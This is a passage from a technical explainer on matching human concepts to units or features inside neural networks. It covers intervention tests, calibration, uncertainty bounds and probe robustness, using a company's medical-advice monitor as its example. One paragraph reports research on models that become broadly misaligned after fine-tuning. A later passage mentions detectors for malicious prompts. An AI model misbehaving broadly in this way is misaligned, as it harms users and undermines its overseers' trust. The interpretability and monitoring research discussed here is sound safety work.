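However, *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can go wrong too. Suppose the inert neuron has value −2 for a male subject and +2 for a female one, while a second direction controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and +1 giving "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Replacing either number alone in the state for "the man" with its value for "the woman" leaves the verb unchanged. But swapping the component along the diagonal between the two directions adds (2, 2) to the state for "the man", giving (0, 1), and the model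 continues with "are".

The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", which no competent model does. The paper calls such a match a parasite feature. If the neuron's activity ranged only from −1 to +1, the same swap would end at (0, 0), on the border between the two verbs, but a map that can also stretch the activity would cross it. In the paper's experiments on real models, a rotation plus a linear adjustment of just two dimensions produced strong effects of this kind. The paper also proves that pure rotations can find parasite features, under stricter conditions.

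Their more worrying example is the carry in addition, because researchers took that hypothesis seriously. Rotations had found only weak evidence for it in Llama-3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map found a two-dimensional part of the activity that changed the answer as predicted. But when they removed that part, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about 99.1% after removing random parts of the same size. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on that part, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

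A removal test is therefore a useful addition to swapping. If the company removes unit A and the model still adds the doctor's line to the right replies, unit A can't be the only thing controlling the line. Another check is to fit a swap to a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, such as that the customer's choice of delivery method controls the doctor's line. If this swap succeeds about as well as the one for the real hypothesis, the method is too flexible for its score to be good evidence.

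### After the model changes

When a company updates its model, a match found in the old version might not hold in the new one. The most direct test would take the unit from the old version and repeat the same swaps on the new one without refitting, but the evidence here is less direct.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, often builds on what the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that begin to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning ("misalignment" here does refer to human values). It reports that this change uses directions the model already had. Blocking a random set of directions during fine-tuning had only 0.7% of the effect of blocking these. The comparison somewhat favors the paper's claim, because it used only one random set and the model uses random directions much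 less to begin with.

If fine-tuning reuses existing directions, a unit could stay active on the same inputs but affect the model's output differently. For example, Unit A might still be active on the same medical texts after an update that trains the model to stop recommending doctors. Its interchange intervention accuracy would then fall sharply, even though its four-cell table would be unchanged.

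There may also be no good match to transfer from one checkpoint to another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted DAS separately to two checkpoints from a model's post-training, looking for the carry in four-digit problems. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once for one checkpoint and eight times for the other. Because the fits were separate and neither worked well, the difference doesn't show whether a good match at one checkpoint would still work at the other.

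Until there is better evidence, the company should treat a match as belonging to one set of weights. It can store its labelled texts and swap pairs and rerun both tests after every update, which takes little compute because neither test needs any training. If only the swaps fail, the model may have stopped using the unit or changed what it does with the concept, and the company should check whether its prediction about the ending still holds. If detection fails as well, it needs to search again. For an autoencoder feature, it should also check that the old autoencoder still reconstructs the new model's activity well, because if it doesn't, the autoencoder may be at fault. The company should also repeat the tests, on new texts, when the system prompt or the kind of customer changes, because this changes the inputs even though the weights stay the same.

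## Attaching a confidence to a match

Every correspondence has a confidence n, and the company would like n = 0.8 to mean that the match has an 80% chance of being right. In most matchers, n is a similarity score and doesn't have this meaning. When Qiang and colleagues define the matching task in *OAEI-LLM-T*, they accept a correspondence if its confidence reaches a "similarity threshold", which treats confidence and similarity as the same thing. Dong, Halevy and Yu note in *Data Integration with Uncertainty* (2007) that schema matchers score their proposals only to rank them, and that these scores aren't true probabilities.

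A similarity score is enough to choose the best candidate, but the company needs a probability to estimate how many of its 50 matches are wrong or to decide whether one match is reliable enough for an alarm.

### Calibration

A confidence is calibrated if, among all matches with a confidence of about p, a share p are correct. Testing this requires matches that people have judged. Suppose the company has proposed units for 200 concepts, used IoU as the confidence, and asked reviewers whether each unit is an acceptable counterpart. It then groups the matches by IoU:

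| IoU | Matches | Average IoU | Judged correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 80 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 60 | 0.4 | 21 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.6 | 32 | 0.80 |
| above 0.7 | 20 | 0.8 | 19 | 0.95 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of matches that are correct, weighted by the number of matches in each confidence band. Here it is 0.13. When used as a confidence, IoU is too high for weak matches and too low for strong ones.

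The company can correct this by using the share of correct matches in each band as its confidence. Unit A, with an IoU of 0.55, then gets n = 0.80, while B and C each get 0.05. n differs from the IoU because it now measures how often reviewers accept a unit with that much overlap.

Confidences can be well calibrated and still fail to separate good matches from bad ones. Reviewers accepted 76 of the 200 matches, so giving every match a confidence of 0.38 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct match, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Here it is about 0.24 for the constant 0.38, 0.14 for raw IoU and 0.12 for the corrected confidence. The last figure is too favourable because the same judgments were used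 to set the confidences and to test them. A fair test needs judged matches that weren't used to set the confidences.

Reviewers should also judge some low-scoring matches, since reviewing only the best proposals gives no information about the rest. If they disagree about a match, its outcome can be the share of reviewers who accept it, as in Cheatham and Hitzler's weighted score.

### Ranked alternatives

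Another way to judge a match is to check whether it also appears in the next-best alignments. *Managing Uncertainty in Schema Matching with Top-K Schema Mappings* (Gal, 2006) illustrates this with the registration forms of two dating sites. A matcher proposed seven pairs of fields. The four pairs for country and the day, month and year of birth were right. The other three were wrong, including one that matched "State (if in USA)" with "I am a".

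The correct pairs had similarities between 0.49 and 0.70, and the remaining similarities ranged from 0 to 0.5. The ranges overlap, and nobody could have known in advance where to put a threshold. Gal therefore generated the ten best complete mappings. The four correct pairs appeared in all ten, while the other fields' matches varied. Keeping only the stable pairs removed all three errors without losing a correct pair. Gal calls this stability analysis and presents it as a way to improve precision, though it loses some recall.

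Suppose the company has three concepts and three units with these IoU scores:

| | Unit A | Unit G | Unit H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Complaint | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Refund request | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The best one-to-one alignment pairs medical advice with A, complaints with G and refund requests with H, for a total of 1.32. The second best swaps G and H and totals 1.29. Medical advice stays with A in both, so that match is much safer than the other two. The third-best alignment no longer pairs medical advice with A, but its total is only 0.55. With so few concepts, the company should check both how far the total drops and which matches stay the same.

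A stable match can still be wrong. If the model has no counterpart for a concept, the nearest unit may appear in every alternative because no other unit is nearly as close.

Ranking alternatives is useful only if better alignments tend to get higher scores. Anaby-Tavor, Gal and Trombetta formalise this as the monotonicity principle in *Evaluating Matching Algorithms*. They present it as sufficient to ensure that the mapping a human would choose ranks close to the matcher's best one, and their experiments support this. Scores can meet this condition without being calibrated, because it concerns only their order. For example, squaring every confidence in the company's calibrated list would keep the matches in the same order but turn 0.80 into 0.64.

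### Probabilistic mappings

Dong and colleagues keep several possible mappings and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Here is a simplified version of their example. A source table lists two addresses for each customer, and a query asks for the towns in people's mailing addresses:

| Customer | Current address | Permanent address |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Leeds | York |
| Ben | Hull | York |

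Suppose "mailing address" corresponds to the current address with probability 0.6 and to the permanent address with probability 0.4. These probabilities can be interpreted in two ways. Under by-table semantics, one mapping is right for the whole table, but we don't know which. Under by-tuple semantics, the right mapping can differ from row to row, since some people get their mail at their current address and others at their permanent one.

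| Result | One mapping for the table | A choice for each row |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds is an answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hull is an answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| York is an answer | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Exactly one customer gets post in York | 0 | 0.48 |
| Both customers get post in York | 0.4 | 0.16 |

When each row has its own choice, York is missing only if both customers use their current address, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. York's probability is therefore 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

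*Aggregate Query Answering under Uncertain Schema Mappings*, by Gal, Martinez and colleagues, extends this to counts and sums, which a system can report as a range, a full distribution or an expected value. For the number of customers who receive post in York, the two semantics give the same range (0 to 2) and the same expected value (0.8), but different distributions.

Dong and colleagues leave the choice of semantics to the application. By-table answers are quick to compute, but choosing a mapping separately for each row gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations for two mappings and 10,000 rows. Computing an exact probability is then intractable in general (#P-complete), though manageable for many common queries.

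The method also needs probabilities to start from, and Dong and colleagues call finding reliable ones a problem for future research. In a longer version of the paper, they point to later work that derives probabilistic mappings from matchers' results. A company that derives probabilities this way can test them on judged matches.

### Two rival units

The same choice arises when two units are candidates for one concept. Suppose unit D has an IoU of 0.52, close to A's 0.55. Judged cases with a similar gap suggest that A is the right counterpart with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. Now suppose a conversation has three replies, each of which activates D but not A. For simplicity, assume the right unit detects the concept perfectly.

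If one unit is right for all texts, the probability that the conversation contains medical advice is 0.4. If the right unit can vary independently across the three replies, the probability is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the conversation only in the second case.

The first interpretation suits true rivals, for example if one of the units tracks general health information. The second is closer to feature splitting, where one unit might cover dosage instructions and the other the remaining advice. But the choice of unit wouldn't then be independent from one reply to the next, because all the replies about doses would belong to the same unit. Dong and colleagues also describe conditional mappings, which depend on a property of the row, and these fit split features better.

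The list of possibilities should also include "neither unit". Otherwise the probabilities of A and D must add up to 1 even when both are poor matches. Dong and colleagues include this option as an empty mapping, which has a probability of 0.2 in one of their examples.

### Keeping a set of candidates

The company can keep a set of units that is likely to include the right one, instead of giving each rival a probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guarantee on how often they include the right answer. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that first predict concepts from an input and then reason with them. These networks can assign high confidence to the wrong concepts even when their final answers are right.

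Adapted to matching, the method would work like this:

1. Collect 99 concepts for which reviewers have identified the right unit, and compute that unit's IoU for each.
2. Sort the 99 scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.30.
3. For a new concept, keep every unit with an IoU of at least 0.30.

The rank in step 2 is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For medical advice, the set would contain A and D but not B or C. A set built this way has at least a 90% chance of including the right unit, whatever the distribution of scores, if the new concept is exchangeable with the judged ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same population. The guarantee holds on average across concepts and may not hold for a particular kind, such as very rare ones. It also assumes that a right unit exists.

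Bortolotti and colleagues then remove candidates that contradict known rules. In their example, a network reads two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. If the set of possible sums contains 11 but no remaining pair of digits adds up to 11, they drop 11. A company could prune its sets similarly, using the relations in its ontology, although those relations are less certain to hold for units than the rules of addition are for digits.

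### Error margins for neurons

Being confident that a unit is the right match is different from being confident in each of its detections. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied detections in a scene-recognition network whose neurons they had labelled by concept induction. For each label, they collected pictures from Google Images and measured two shares:

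- target activation, the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron, which is the neuron's recall
- non-target activation, the share of pictures without the concept that activate it, which is b/(b + d) in the four-cell table and is usually called the false positive rate

They used four thresholds for non-target activation: above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's highest recorded activation. They define a label's error margin as its non-target activation at a given threshold.

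Several neurons responded to skyscrapers, so Dalal and colleagues also measured how often they fired together. These are the results for any activation above zero:

| Neurons that must all fire | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring four neurons to fire instead of one cuts non-target activation by three quarters but misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers. The neurons tend to fire falsely on the same pictures. If neurons 22, 54 and 63 fired independently on pictures without skyscrapers, all three would fire together on about 20% of them, but they actually do so on 29%.

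Raising the threshold to 20% of the maximum lowers the four neurons' non-target activation to 0.9%. However, the paper gives target activation only for the zero threshold, so it is unclear how many skyscrapers the higher threshold would miss.

To test the margins on new pictures, Dalal and colleagues took 1,050 random images from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. The existing labels had gaps, so they paid crowd workers to mark which of the relevant concepts each image showed, with five people per batch of 30 images. These are some of the non-target activations at the 20% threshold:

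| Label | Google Images | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Building and dome | 45.1% | 5.9% |
| Central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Building (two neurons) | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Crosswalk | 6.8% | 16.4% |

Non-target activation was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of 132 tests (33 labels at four thresholds each). The overall decrease was also significant in a further test, but that test included only labels that had already passed the first, so it adds little evidence. The margin did not hold for buffets because the share on new images was twice as high.

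### Why a 12% margin can mean 70% false detections

Dalal and colleagues interpret the buffet margin as follows. If it holds, then whenever neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet, and this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of non-buffet pictures that activate the neuron. The share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If π is the share of pictures with the concept, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

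share of detections that are wrong = (1 − π)F / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The following calculations are not in the paper. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures show buffets and the neuron fires on all 50. It also fires on 12.4% of the other 950, or about 118. So 118 of the 168 pictures it fires on, or 70%, show no buffet.

| Pictures that show buffets | Detections that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 70% |
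| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |

Under this assumption, the 12.4% claim is true only if at least 47% of the pictures show buffets. The assumption is also generous, because the neuron fired at all on only 83.6% of the Google pictures of buffets, and a higher threshold can't raise that figure. At that recall, about 74% of detections would be wrong if 5% of pictures showed buffets. For the skyscraper neurons, the same calculation with a 5% base rate gives a precision of 9% for neuron 22 alone and 24% for all four together.

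Because medical advice is rare, 36% of unit A's activations are false even though its false positive rate is only 1.9% (180/9,600). If the share of texts with medical advice fell from 4% to 1% while the unit's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, 70% of its activations would be false. The company should therefore record recall and the false positive rate for each unit and recompute precision whenever the concept's frequency changes. It should also remeasure the false positive rate if near misses, such as general health questions, become more frequent.

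### Language models as reviewers

Matches with middling confidence benefit most from a second check. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) used the matcher LogMap to select its uncertain matches, then asked a language model to accept or reject each one. LogMapLLM uses this method. The best prompt included each concept's name, synonyms and parent class, and asked whether the two concepts mean the same thing.

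LogMap was good at identifying doubtful matches. Over nine tasks, about half of the matches it selected as doubtful were correct, and its own decisions on them were little better than chance. The best reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct matches (its sensitivity) and rejected 73% of the wrong ones (its specificity), averaged over the tasks. Its performance varied widely, with a sensitivity of 94% on one pair of disease vocabularies but only 48% on a pair of large medical ontologies.

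The full alignments improved only modestly, because the model reviewed a small part of each. Average precision rose from 0.81 to 0.85, recall fell slightly, and the F-measure rose from 0.737 to 0.749. A simulated reviewer who answers wrongly 20% of the time did about as well, and one with 30% errors still improved on LogMap alone. The experiments cost less than $50 in total, and most of the models were small and cheap, so today's stronger models may do better.

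A reviewer's error rates show how much each answer should change the confidence in a match. If π is the confidence before the review, the confidence after a "yes" is

π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity))

With the average rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives:

| Confidence before review | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
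| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

The middle row is close to LogMap's uncertain matches. In the first row, where only one proposal in ten is right, three quarters of the matches the reviewer accepts are still wrong. The last row corresponds to unit A after calibration, where a single "no" would leave the company with about even odds.

Error rates can also change from one model version to the next. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang and colleagues compared the errors ten models made on the anatomy task. Models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families were more likely to leave out matches in the reference, while the Gemma and ChatGLM models were more likely to add matches not in the reference, some of which may be correct. Llama 3 was also more likely to leave out matches, but Llama 3.1 was not. A company that replaces its reviewing model should measure both error rates again.

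Asking the same model several times is unlikely to help. Lushnei and colleagues repeated some of their tests four times, and performance barely varied, so the repeated answers probably contain the same mistakes.

### Crowds as reviewers

A crowd's votes also need converting into a probability. *Crowd-OM*, which weights workers by their accuracy on questions with known answers, adds up the accuracies of the workers who vote "equivalent" and divides by the total number of workers. By default, it accepts matches that score above 0.5, and users can raise this threshold for fields such as biomedicine. In Qiang and colleagues' test with 100 simulated workers, the weighting helped most when between 10% and 60% of them were experts.

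The weighted score is not a probability. Suppose five workers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and all of them accept a match. The score is their average accuracy, 0.68, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would reject a match that everyone accepted. If the workers err independently, and equally often on right and wrong matches, each vote to accept multiplies the odds that the match is correct by accuracy/(1 − accuracy). Starting from even odds, the five votes give 9 × 9 × 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 121.5 to 1, a probability of 0.99. Real workers share misunderstandings, so the true probability would be lower. The company could estimate it by checking how often unanimous votes are right.

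None of these error rates applies directly to units in a network. The reviewers in these studies compared concepts that had names and, in most cases, definitions or parent classes, whereas a reviewer of units has to read texts that activate the unit and texts that don't. The company can measure its own reviewers' error rates by mixing in pairs with known answers, as *Crowd-OM* does. The wrong pairs should include hard ones, such as medical advice paired with a unit for veterinary advice. The right pairs can use units that scored well on human labels and also passed the swap tests. *Crowd-OM* keeps the proportion of easy and hard questions the same for right and wrong pairs. That precaution is sensible here too, because a reviewer tested only on easy wrong pairs will appear to have higher specificity than they have on real candidates.

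## Bounding the error of a match from a sample

Unit A's IoU of 0.55 comes from 10,000 texts, and another 10,000 texts from the same customers would give a slightly different figure. The company wants to know the IoU over all its conversations, including future ones. Yan and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the sample IoU and this overall IoU. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of a single estimate and a union bound to extend the result to a search over many estimates.

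### The error of a single score

Hoeffding's inequality applies to shares. Draw n texts independently from a population in which a share p has some property, and let p̂ be the share in the sample. Then for any margin t,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the radius

r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share in the sample is within r of the true share. Accuracy is a share of all the sampled texts, so its r is 0.014 for 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05.

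IoU is also a share, but only of the texts in the union. If the company discards every text that neither activates unit A nor shows the concept, 580 remain, and 320 of them do both. The inequality then applies with n = 580, and the radius is 0.056. Similarly, precision is a share of the 500 texts that activate the unit, and recall is a share of the 400 that show the concept. Yan and colleagues' main table defines the cells as shares of the probing set, but the formulas work only with counts, as in their appendix. With shares, unit A's radius would be 5.6, even though IoU ranges only from 0 to 1.

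AUROC needs a different inequality because it compares pairs of texts, and pairs that share a text aren't independent. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues used McDiarmid's inequality in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*. It works for any score that a single text can change only slightly. Replacing one of the m positive texts changes AUROC by at most 1/m, and replacing one of the n other texts changes it by at most 1/n. The resulting radius is the same as for a share measured on mn/(m + n) texts, which is 384 texts when there are 400 positive texts and 9,600 others.

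### The cost of searching

These radii are valid if the company chose unit A beforehand or on other texts. If it picked A because A scored best on these texts, luck probably contributed to the score. The union bound allows for this. If each of M estimates has at most a δ/M chance of missing by more than its radius, the chance that any of them does is at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/M gives

r = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

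Yan and colleagues state the theorem for a fixed neuron and a list of M candidate concepts. The company instead has one concept and many candidate units. The proof still works with M as the number of units, because units and concepts are both functions in it that give each text a value. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved this version for AUROC, with fixed labels and a finite set of scoring functions.

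Here are the radii for unit A at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that the company searched a dictionary of 65,536 features:

| Measure | Texts that count | Radius, A chosen beforehand | Radius, A picked from 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| IoU | 580 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Precision | 500 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Recall | 400 | 0.068 | 0.136 |
| AUROC | 384 | 0.069 | 0.139 |

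Unit A's true IoU is therefore between about 0.50 and 0.61 if the company chose the unit beforehand, and between about 0.44 and 0.66 if it found the unit by searching. Searching 65,536 features only doubles the radius because M appears inside a logarithm. Searching 40 dictionaries of that size would raise the radius to just 0.126. Halving a radius takes four times as many labeled texts.

Fixing the concept rather than the unit has the advantage of limiting the radius for IoU. Each unit has its own union and so its own radius, but every union includes the 400 texts that show the concept, so no unit's radius can exceed 0.136. The radius for precision has no such limit, because a unit might be active on only one text.

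This also limits how much better than unit A another feature could be. No feature scored above 0.55, so none has a true IoU above 0.55 + 0.136, or about 0.69. Unit A's true IoU is at least 0.44, so it is within 0.25 of the highest true IoU in the dictionary. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any population of texts if the sample is random.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it must hold for every possible value of p. For a unit chosen beforehand, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.04 instead of 0.056. The approximation is reasonable for a union of 580 texts but unreliable for a concept with only a few positives.

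### Searching for a list instead of a single match

The union bound limits the chance of even one bad estimate. If the company only wants a list of features related to medical advice, a looser goal is often enough. It still needs to correct for the number of tests, because a 5% significance test on 65,536 unrelated features would pass about 3,300 of them. Méloux and colleagues show this problem in a language model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, many components of the model's activity correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. They expect a standard correction to remove these results.

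*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries in the list. The method builds a "knockoff" of each feature, a random copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels. It then fits one classifier to the features and knockoffs together and records how much more weight each feature gets than its knockoff. A knockoff can get more weight than its feature only by luck, so the number of knockoffs that do so by some margin estimates how many useless features exceed their knockoffs by the same margin.

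Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences and the small language model Pythia-70M. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, but the method can't handle more features than texts, so he tested only the 512 most active. At a target rate of 10%, 129 passed. The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features, and he drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are usually exactly zero. He also concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but a feature can fail the test just because the sample is too small.

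Passing means only that a feature carries some information about the label, so even the broad unit C would probably pass easily.

### What the simulations found

Yan and colleagues checked their theory on artificial data for two concepts, a common one present in 5% of inputs and a rare one present in 0.1%. The unit was active on 5% of inputs in both cases. For each concept, they drew 1,000 datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of each measure's error.

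Accuracy had the smallest errors for both concepts. For the common concept, AUROC came next, and IoU, precision and recall had similar errors. For the rare concept, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. In 10,000 texts, a concept with a frequency of 0.001 has about ten positives, and recall depends only on those ten. The union used for IoU still contains about 500 texts because the unit is active so often.

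The error for IoU on the rare concept is small in absolute terms but large relative to the IoU itself. The unit's true IoU in that simulation is only 0.018, because nearly all its activations are false positives. With 10,000 texts, the typical 95% error is about 0.012, two thirds of the true value.

Accuracy has a similar problem, since it failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Even with a radius of 0.014, the accuracy ranges overlap for unit A (0.974) and a unit that is never active (0.960). IoU has a larger radius, but the two units' values, 0.55 and 0, are far apart. The company should choose a measure based on what the measure detects, then collect enough texts to estimate it.

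A second simulation tested the search. Each run created one unit and 1,000 concepts with frequencies from 0.01% to 10%, picked the best-scoring concept, and measured how far its true similarity to the unit fell below the highest among the 1,000. This gap shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts.

Yan and colleagues have no formula for the radius of correlation or AUPRC. The errors of these measures also shrank roughly as 1/√n in their simulations, but without a formula, a company that ranks units by correlation has to estimate the radius by resampling its texts.

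### Trained directions need fresh texts

The union bound needs a finite list of candidates, fixed before anyone looks at the labels. A dictionary of features qualifies if nobody used the labels to train it. A direction trained on the labels is chosen from infinitely many candidates, so M is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

A capacity bound avoids this by counting only the different labellings that directions can produce on the given texts. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) derives such bounds for AUROC. Directions in a layer of Gemma-2-9B can fit almost any labelling of 3,585 texts, so the count is at least about 2³⁵⁸⁵. Substituting this count for M gives an IoU radius of about 1.5, which is too wide to rule out any value because IoU lies between 0 and 1.

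The company solves the problem by training the direction on one set of texts, freezing its weights and threshold, and scoring it once on a held-out set. The direction is then the only candidate, so M = 1.

Splitting the sample can also help when choosing a feature. Suppose the company picks the best feature on 5,000 texts and scores it on the other 5,000. The union shrinks to about 290 texts, but the radius falls from 0.113 to 0.080. At 95% confidence, an even split gives a smaller radius whenever there are more than 40 candidates. However, the company chooses using only half the data, so it may pick a worse feature.

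*ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the features that represent a concept in images, holds out 20% of the concept's images. It splits by image so that patches from one image never appear on both sides. The company should likewise split by customer, because replies to the same person resemble each other. *ESSI* also uses its held-out images to choose how many features to keep, up to 64, so its final accuracy on them is slightly too high.

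*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split 1,200 text sequences into three sets, for training an autoencoder, selecting features and testing them. The twelve "most selective" features in its first run depended on tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. A share estimated from 3 cases has a radius of 0.78, and one from 29 cases has a radius of 0.25. The study then required at least 60 occurrences, which keeps the radius to 0.18 or less.

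### Sets of candidates from resampled data

When several candidates score about equally well, Yan and colleagues return a set of them. Their procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, is simple:

1. Draw K new datasets from the probing set, each of the same size, by sampling with replacement.
2. Run the search on each and record the winner.
3. Add candidates to the set, starting with the most frequent winner, until the set accounts for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95 out of 100.

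The network processes the inputs only once, so 100 runs added just 30% to the computing time in one test. Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to Network Dissection, which compares neurons with objects that people have marked in images, and found that the labels depended on the particular images used. In the image network ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label was chosen in 79% of the runs on average. In the newer ConvNeXt, the figure was only 28%, and it took about seven labels per neuron to cover 90% of the runs.

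The paper also gives a formula for the chance that the set contains the right concept, but the formula is wrong as printed. Let k be the number of runs whose winner is in the set, and p the chance that a single run picks a wrong winner. If the right concept is outside the set, all k of those runs were errors. The chance that the set contains the right concept is therefore at least the chance of fewer than k errors:

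Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

The main text stops the sum at K − k − 1 instead, and the appendix does the same and also swaps p and 1 − p. For K = 100, k = 95 and p = 0.1, the main text's version gives 0.02, the appendix's gives almost 0 and the corrected one gives almost 1. If every run picks a winner in the set, which should be the most favourable case, both printed versions give exactly 0.

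Even the corrected formula doesn't give a valid guarantee, because it assumes independent runs and all the resamples come from one dataset. If the wrong unit happens to match clearly better in that dataset, it will also match better in nearly all 100 resamples. The formula would still give practically 1 for p = 0.4, which is far too optimistic for evidence from one dataset.

The theorem also requires the right candidate to have a clear lead. In the company's search, that lead would have to be about 0.25 in true IoU to keep the chance of choosing the wrong candidate below 5%, but unit A's measured lead over D is 0.03.

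The union bound lets the company build a set that contains, with 95% probability, the unit with the highest true IoU. The company keeps every unit whose measured IoU plus its radius is at least 0.44, the lower limit for unit A. No radius exceeds 0.136, so any unit that scored below 0.30 is excluded. The set includes units A and D but not B or C. It may be long, but the resampling results can help identify the strongest alternatives to A within it.

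### Errors that the radius leaves out

The radius covers only random sampling error. It assumes that the company drew its texts independently from the population it cares about and that the labels are correct.

Wrong labels can cause far more error than sampling. With the imperfect labelling model from the earlier example, a perfect unit had a measured IoU of 0.41. The union has 880 texts, so the radius is 0.05, and the range of 0.36 to 0.46 excludes the true value of 1. Collecting more texts with the same labeller would narrow the range around the wrong number. The company has to correct the labels first, and the correction adds its own uncertainty.

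If the company also fixes 20 possible thresholds per unit in advance and keeps the best, it can count each unit as 20 candidates, which raises unit A's radius from 0.113 to 0.124. This calculation doesn't apply if the company tunes thresholds freely on the texts it scores. *SynthSAEBench* tries 499 thresholds for each probe on a separate validation set and computes the final score on other data.

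The bound also can't be used to detect a missing candidate. Yan and colleagues mention a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If the list of concepts doesn't include such markings, "lung opacity" may get the highest score, and that score may be estimated accurately. Testing more X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the mistake. For the company, the missing candidate would be a unit outside the dictionary it searched.

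Finally, the population can change. In the earlier case, medical advice falls from 4% to 1% of texts while unit A's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Of every 10,000 texts, 80 are then in both extensions and 286 are in at least one, so the IoU is 0.28, far below the lower limit of 0.44.

### Evidence on changed inputs

A unit's behaviour can also change. The best evidence comes from probes. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is reliable. They made the training data less and less like the test data while keeping the amount of training data constant.

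The score measures how well a probe sorts good answers from bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The table shows averages over three datasets of short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is a baseline that uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer and needs no training.

| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Two-layer attention probe | Model's own probability |
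|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

The two probes are indistinguishable on the data they were trained for, but on a different task one keeps about half its score and the other does worse than chance. No sampling bound computed on the original data could have shown this, because such a bound applies only to data from the same distribution.

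For longer answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Part of this drop depends on the grading method. When a language model judged the answers, the same probe kept between 46% and 81% of its short-answer score. Stacey and colleagues also found that new linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same dataset. The information was still in the model's activity, but its relation to correctness had changed.

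Other studies suggest what probes learn instead of the concept. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to rate how well people write in a foreign language. Performance fell by 37.9% on other collections of texts, and the study concludes that the probes had picked up topic and language. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) looked for such shortcuts among autoencoder features used to detect malicious prompts. It removed one dataset at a time from the training data and checked whether each feature kept its weight in the classifier. It labelled features "dataset shortcuts" if their weight disappeared or changed sign. Some of these features only recognised the format of one dataset, such as emails.

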